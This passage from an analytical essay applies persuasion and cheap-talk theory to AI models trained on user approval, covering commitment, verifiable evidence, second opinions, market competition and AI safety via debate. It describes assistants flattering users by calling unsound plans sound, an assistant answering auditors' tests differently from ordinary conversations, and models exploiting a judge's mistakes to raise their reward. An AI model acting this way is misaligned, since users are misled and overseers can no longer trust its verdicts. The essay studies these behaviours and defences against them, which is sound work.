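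| Probability that the official report is genuine (χ) | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

With full commitment, the leader commissions a vague report from which the firm gains nothing. At χ = 2/3, the firm would disbelieve good news from a vague report, so the leader must commission one that reveals everything. The firm then earns more, even though the leader falsifies some reports. If χ falls any lower, even a fully revealing official report cannot persuade the firm to make the large investment, and communication collapses. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such a sudden collapse can occur, for some prior, whenever the sender's interests conflict with telling the truth.

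The doubtful user doesn't get the firm's windfall. She goes ahead after hearing "sound" only if the assistant says it about at most 3/7 of unsound plans. When the official policy doesn't bind the assistant, it calls every plan sound, so even a perfectly honest policy must bind it at least 4/7 of the time for her to go ahead. If the policy binds exactly 4/7 of the time, the company would make it perfectly honest, but she would still be right only 70% of the time. If the assistant could tell an auditor's tests from ordinary conversations, the auditor might see only answers given under the honest policy.

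Evidence that the sender can't fake can sometimes make up for weak commitment. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, consider a sender who privately gathers evidence and chooses which of it to show. Under general conditions, she can do as well as she would with full commitment, even though the receiver doesn't know how much evidence she could have collected. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that in many natural settings, enough uncertainty about the sender's type keeps her below the full-commitment payoff. An assistant that reaches this payoff doesn't necessarily help the user, because the doubtful user gains nothing from the assistant's best full-commitment policy.

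### People with different degrees of commitment

Fréchette and colleagues tested partial commitment on 384 students. An urn held one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour of the ball drawn, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender announced a rule and could secretly revise it after seeing the ball. The announced rule applied 20%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. Senders in half of the groups could lie about the colour, while the rest could only withhold it.

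They measured informativeness by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. This correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they fully reveal the colour.

| How often the announced rule applied | Sender can lie: theory | Sender can lie: observed | Sender can only withhold: theory | Sender can only withhold: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
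| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment changed behaviour in the predicted directions. When senders could lie and their announced rules applied 80% of the time, those rules alone had an informativeness of 0.43, compared with 0.02 for the secret revisions. Receivers also relied more on an announced rule when it was more likely to apply.

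At full commitment, messages were more than twice as informative when lying was banned, although the theory predicts that the ban should make no difference. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness". Some senders behaved as though their commitment did not bind them, so they lied freely when lying was allowed and revealed everything when it was banned.

Training on immediate ratings could make an assistant behave much like these senders, because a frozen reward model doesn't account for the trust each lie destroys. If so, giving users evidence that the assistant can't fake should help them more than holding the assistant to an announced policy, even where the theory predicts that both work equally well.

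### Publishing how often the assistant says yes

A company might find it easier to publish how often its assistant calls plans sound than to prove how it decides which ones to call sound. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study what a sender can credibly promise if receivers see only how often she sends each message. She can change her policy undetected as long as those frequencies stay the same.

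The first example is a used-car seller whose numbers match those of the doubtful user. 30% of the cars are good, a buyer needs to be at least 50% sure that a car is good, and the seller's best policy under full commitment passes 60% of the cars. But an unsold good car is worth more to the seller than an unsold bad one, and she can secretly fail good cars and pass the same number of bad ones in their place without changing the pass rate. Buyers who foresee this ignore the grades, so they learn nothing useful from them.

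A school grading its students has the opposite incentive. It wants employers to hire all of them but gains more from placing an able student than a weak one. Swapping the two students' grades would hurt the school, so the grading policy it would choose under full commitment is credible.

An assistant rewarded only for thumbs-up falls between the two, because it earns the same for calling a plan "sound" whether or not the plan is. Lin and Liu show that every policy that receivers would want to follow is then credible. If users know that the assistant calls 60% of plans sound, they can rely on it to say this of no more than 3/7 of the unsound ones. If they know it calls only 30% sound, they can rely on it to be completely honest. This assurance is fragile, though, because the assistant gains nothing by making sure that the 30% it calls sound are the ones that are.

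A company could also be in the car seller's position. If it charges by usage, and users whose scripts fail come back with many more questions, it earns more when unsound plans go ahead than when sound ones do, so publishing the frequencies would achieve nothing.

### Combining a bond with a reward

Audits, fixed versions and published frequencies can commit a company to a policy, but the company still prefers the policy with the highest reward. If doubtful users give a thumbs-up once the probability that a plan is sound reaches 1/2, that policy calls 60% of plans sound. Late ratings and penalties for false verdicts can give honesty the highest reward, but they don't show users which policy the company has chosen.

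Weak versions of both can work well together. Suppose c = 1 and only 5% of ratings come after the outcome. A false "sound" then earns 0.9 instead of 1, which is far too small a loss to stop the flattery. But if an auditor also requires the assistant to call exactly 30% of plans sound, every false "sound" replaces a true one and loses 0.1, which is enough to make the assistant pick the sound plans.

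| Ratings that come after the outcome (c = 1) | The company chooses how often to say "sound" | An auditor fixes the share at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Says it of 60% of plans, and users are right 70% of the time | Honest verdicts are credible, but nothing rewards them |
| 5% | Says it of 60% of plans, and users are right 70% of the time | Says it of the sound plans only, and users are always right |
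| More than 50% | Says it of the sound plans only, and users are always right | Says it of the sound plans only, and users are always right |

Under graded approval, the auditor might not need to fix the share, because a company that can commit already prefers full honesty if correct decisions earn it even a small reward.

The auditor has to know what share of plans is sound, and that share can change. If users learn to write better scripts and 40% of them are now sound, an assistant still held to calling 30% sound has to call a quarter of the sound ones unsound.

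## Consulting several assistants

A user who doubts one assistant's verdict can ask a second. How much this helps her depends on how her decision affects the second assistant's reward, and on whether the two assistants can prove what they say or have committed to an answering policy. Suppose the first assistant earns 1 when she gives a thumbs-up and goes ahead with her plan. The second may be rewarded in the same way, or it may be a critic that earns 1 when she drops the plan.

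### Evidence from opposing sides

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant verifiable information. Competition may be unnecessary if the receiver is sophisticated and knows what the parties want and which facts they have information about, because she can assume the worst about anything withheld, which leads even a single party to disclose. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition isn't generally enough, but it can work when the parties' interests are opposed.

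In the script example, suppose the first assistant can prove that a sound plan is sound and the critic can prove that an unsound plan is unsound. One of them always gains by proving the truth, so both users are right every time, even if they infer nothing from silence. With only the first assistant, the confident user could end up in the silent equilibrium and be right only 70% of the time.

The critic also helps when only faults can be proven, as is common with software. The first assistant never gains by proving a fault, but the critic does whenever the confident user would otherwise go ahead. If evidence exists for only half of all plans, the critic exposes 15 of the 30 unsound plans in every 100, and the user is right 85% of the time instead of 70%.

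Adding a second assistant with the same reward doesn't change this. If a confident user already approves when the assistants stay silent, neither assistant has a reason to prove anything.

### Two assistants with only words

When the user can't check anything, the critic doesn't help either. Each assistant's reward depends only on whether the user goes ahead, so the assistants face the same contest whether the plan is sound or unsound. Because one assistant's gain is the other's loss, each one's chance of winning under optimal play is also the same in both cases. The user is therefore as likely to go ahead with an unsound plan as with a sound one, and is right at most 70% of the time. In the simplest case, one assistant always says "sound" and the other always says "unsound".

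Two assistants that both want the user's approval will both say "sound". In theory, she could deter this by concluding "unsound" whenever they disagree. Neither could then gain by being the only one to flatter her, so honesty from both would be an equilibrium. But saying "sound" never earns an assistant less approval than saying "unsound", and it earns more whenever the other assistant also says "sound", so training on approval would push both towards saying it.

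A second opinion can help more if the senders care about the state as well as the user's action. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision maker who consults two experts in turn about a one-dimensional state. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. The experts never reveal everything in this setup, but when their biases are opposed, adding a chance for rebuttal can produce full revelation.

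Full revelation is much easier when the state has several dimensions. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proves that two senders can then generally reveal everything, however large the conflict of interest.

Suppose the user's records contain addresses and phone numbers. The script correctly handles a share ω₁ of the addresses and ω₂ of the phone numbers. The user leaves a share a₁ of the addresses and a₂ of the phone numbers to the script, and her loss is (a₁ − ω₁)² + (a₂ − ω₂)². Assistant A wants both a₁ and a₂ to be 0.2 higher than is best for her. Assistant B wants a₁ to be 0.2 higher and a₂ to be 0.2 lower. She asks A only for the difference, ω₁ − ω₂, and B only for the sum, ω₁ + ω₂, and works out ω₁ and ω₂ from the two answers.

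If the true shares are 0.6 and 0.4, A's honest answer is a difference of 0.2 and B's is a sum of 1. If A reports a difference of 0.3 instead, the user infers shares of 0.65 and 0.35. A's preferred choice is 0.8 and 0.6, so its loss rises from 0.08 to 0.085. A can't gain by lying, because a lie about the difference raises one share and lowers the other by the same amount, while both shares are higher in A's preferred choice. B can't gain either, because a lie about the sum moves both shares in the same direction, while B's preferred choice has one share higher and the other lower.

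In general, the user asks each assistant about the direction at right angles to its bias. For losses of this kind and simultaneous reports, the working-paper version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* requires only that the two biases don't lie along the same line. (The shares also need some room to move. Near 0 or 1, a lie could imply an impossible share, and the user would have to decide which assistant to disbelieve.)

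If both assistants want her to rely more on the script for everything, she can believe either of them about the difference but not about the total, so she could have learned just as much from one.

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested the construction in the laboratory with two possible values on each of two dimensions. Receivers could learn more from two senders than from one. How much they learned depended partly on whether a sender's interests matched the receiver's on one of the dimensions.

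### Two assistants bound to their policies

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, study several senders who choose what information to produce before they know what it will show. Competition can increase or reduce what the receiver learns. If each sender can by itself turn any outcome into any more informative one, competition never leaves the receiver with less information than the senders would reveal if they colluded, whatever the senders' preferences. This condition fails if, for instance, each assistant can read only half of the script.

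When the condition holds, the critic forces full revelation. Suppose the two policies leave the user with a posterior of 0.4 on some plans. She drops those plans, so the first assistant would gain by revealing more about them, because some would then earn a thumbs-up. If her posterior were 0.6, the critic would gain by revealing more. Neither can take back what the other has revealed, so the outcome is stable only when she is certain.

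The doubtful user may be no better off consulting two approval-seeking assistants than one. If the assistants between them describe 3/7 of unsound plans as sound, approval is at its maximum of 60%, and neither gains by revealing more. Full revelation is also an equilibrium, since neither assistant can undo the other's disclosure, but both get less approval from it.

The table gives the share of decisions that the confident user gets right. The figures for words alone leave out the fragile equilibrium in which two flatterers keep each other honest.

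| What the assistants can do | One approval-seeking assistant | Two with the same reward | One and a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only words | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Prove what they say | 70% or 100% | 70% or 100% | 100% |
| Commit to a policy | 70% | 70% if they settle on the outcome they prefer | 100% |

In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wu and Ye had people play either a single committed sender or one of two competing senders who revealed information in turn. The two competing senders revealed more in total than the single sender, and the first of them used a noisy signal less often than the single sender did.

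### A market of differently biased assistants

Collina and colleagues ask when competition gives a user what a perfectly aligned assistant would, even though no company offers one. Their main condition, *approximate market alignment*, concerns the companies as a group. There must be non-negative weights wᵢ and a constant c such that, for every action and state,

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c is within ε of the user's own payoff,

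where Uᵢ is company i's payoff.

Their example is a doctor who consults several medical models, each built or sponsored by a drug maker. Each model's payoff is higher when the patient gets better treatment, but also when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Since each drug has a single maker, these biases cancel out in the average when all the makers take part. Suppose there are two drugs, and each model's payoff is the patient's benefit plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average payoff is then the benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor picks, so ε = 0.

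A bias that the companies share does not cancel. If some patients need no drug, the average payoff includes the extra 0.1 only when the doctor prescribes one, so even the best constant leaves ε at 0.05.

Collina and colleagues prove three results for companies that commit to conversation rules and are in equilibrium with one another.

| How the user consults the assistants | Further assumption | Her payoff in every equilibrium |
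|---|---|---|
| Talks to all of them, knows their rules and responds optimally | A perfectly aligned assistant could lead her to the best action | Within 2ε of what that assistant would give her |
| Talks to all of them, states her estimates honestly and usually picks the best action | Her information and theirs are substitutes, so each is worth less once the other is known | Within 2ε of the best possible, less two error terms |
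| Evaluates each of them, then uses only the best | None | Within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her |

The proofs use the same argument. In equilibrium, no company gains by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned assistant would use, so the weighted sum of the companies' payoffs is no higher after such a switch. That sum tracks the user's own payoff to within ε both before and after the switch, so the switch can't raise her payoff by more than 2ε. The argument works only if the switch has the same effect whichever company makes it. The further assumptions ensure this exactly or approximately, and it holds automatically when the user uses a single assistant.

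In the second result, the user picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(λ × its estimated value). With two actions and λ = 10, her imperfect choices reduce the value she gets by at most 0.07. The other error term shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. The proof needs about 600 trillion rounds to guarantee that, in 99% of conversations, the estimated values of both actions are accurate to within 0.1. Real conversations might converge much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

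Opposed interests aren't enough to help the user if the companies ignore each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose payoffs add up to the judge's. If each commits to the policy that would be best if it were the only sender, the judge does no better than with no information. The same happens to the confident user. The approval-seeking assistant gives her no information, since she already goes ahead without it. The critic calls all 30 unsound plans unsound, along with 30 of the 70 sound ones. She drops those 60 plans and is right 70% of the time, as she would be with no advice. A company that trains its assistant without regard to what rivals tell the same user is choosing a policy as if it were the only sender.

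### Whether the condition can hold

To test the market condition, Collina and colleagues wrote 100 variants of a prompt asking a model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, and 100 variants of another asking it to rate films. They then looked for the weighted combination of the variants' scores that best matched the original prompt's scores for the scenarios, and the one that best matched average human ratings for the films. The best combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single variant on the scenarios and 75% less on the films. A plain average did poorly, and on films it was worse than the best single variant. In survey data on political and social questions, weighted combinations of up to nine models matched individual people's answers better than any single model did.

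They also computed equilibria for markets of up to six assistants. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, and in most cases adding a second assistant raised the payoff substantially.

These results show that combining models can cancel out errors that differ between them. But if the assistants' payoffs depend only on approval, no weighted sum of those payoffs depends on the truth. With the approval-seeking assistant and the critic, ε is 1/2, so the guarantee is zero, even though the pair would reveal everything if both committed. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Adding a small reward for correct decisions to both assistants' payoffs makes the condition hold, because the two approval terms cancel and the remainder is proportional to the user's payoff.

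If two assistants are both biased toward the user going ahead, their biases can't cancel out. Even if both are also rewarded for accuracy, the guarantee is empty unless accuracy counts for more than approval. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to many users with different aims, but under its stronger condition, each company's own payoff must be close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs.

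Collina and colleagues also suggest that the condition could arise by chance, if every company tries to match its assistant's payoff to the user's and their errors are independent. For two actions and two states, about 254 such assistants would bring ε below 0.1 with 95% probability. A shared bias towards approval wouldn't average out, however many assistants there were.

Independence matters for ordinary second opinions too. Suppose two assistants each flatter the user by calling one in five unsound plans "sound", and the doubtful user goes ahead only if both say "sound". If they flatter the same plans, she is right 86% of the time, the same as with one assistant. If they flatter independently, both are wrong about only 4% of unsound plans, and she is right 97% of the time. But if the companies then train for approval from users who compare answers, each assistant can flatter 65% of unsound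 plans. Both will call about 3/7 of unsound plans "sound", and she will be back to being right 70% of the time.

Current models' errors seem far from independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It lists training on human feedback as one possible cause, along with overlapping data and similar designs. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. These results concern forecasting errors rather than flattery, but agreement between such models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent advisers would be.

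### Choosing an assistant after a trial

Collina and colleagues' third result describes a familiar practice, in which a user or her employer tries several assistants and keeps the best. The result assumes that the user can tell which assistant leads her to the best decisions.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice.

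*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also found that the assistant least likely to drop correct answers under pressure wasn't the one users rated highest. Making an assistant more sycophantic than the baseline didn't significantly raise its ratings, which fits with Conlon and Schwardmann, who found no demand for extra flattery.

If users try out assistants and choose by feel, they reward the same thing that a thumbs-up does, and competition gives companies one more reason to supply it. Choosing by outcomes is easier than it sounds. The assistant that flatters one unsound plan in five leads doubtful users to the wrong decision on 14% of their plans, and in every case the mistake is to run an unsound script. An employer who tracked 20 plans would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, whereas an honest assistant would cause none.

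### Debate

Companies have little reason to sell an assistant that is rewarded when users drop their plans, but a developer can train one. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two models argue for different answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The debaters are opposed senders and the judge is the receiver.

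Debate can work only if the truth gives one side better arguments, for instance because the judge can check a step that the opponent points out. Otherwise, the judge would be equally likely to pick either side whatever the truth, and debate would fail for the same reason as the critic without evidence. Debate is therefore closer to verifiable disclosure than to cheap talk.

A dishonest debater can try to make checking impossible by splitting an easy question into many hard ones. The opponent may know there is a flaw but be unable to find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the opponent, called the estimator, only has to give a probability for each subclaim. The first debater, called the prover, must then say whether one of these probabilities is too high or too low. An honest estimator can win against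 any incorrect argument, but an honest prover can be sure of winning only if a further stability condition holds.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the model presented its solutions alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic with the opposite reward largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from checking the answers directly. The same model played both roles, so a second copy of an assistant can help if its reward opposes the first's.

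The critic could also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to at most 150 words, and they think training would probably lead to this kind of exploitation by default.

A judge also has to use the criticism properly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. For three pairs, a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a balanced measure of accuracy, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. For the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Rebuttals had no measurable benefit, although they can change the outcome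 in Krishna and Morgan's theory.

Results with human judges are encouraging but mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. It didn't improve after a conversation with a single advocate, but this was an easy baseline to beat because the advocate was assigned the true answer in some runs and the false answer in others. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

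The main objection is that the more persuasive argument may not be the true one. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one language model, so the average may overstate the effect of such tricks in general.

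If both debaters learned the same tricks, the advantages might cancel out, unless the tricks helped false answers more. Carro and colleagues found some sign that they do. When similar judges discussed a debate as a group, those in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one, though the pattern reversed in more diverse groups. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds that small errors by the judge can reduce accuracy disproportionately, and that cooperating models can sometimes teach a learner more than opposing ones.
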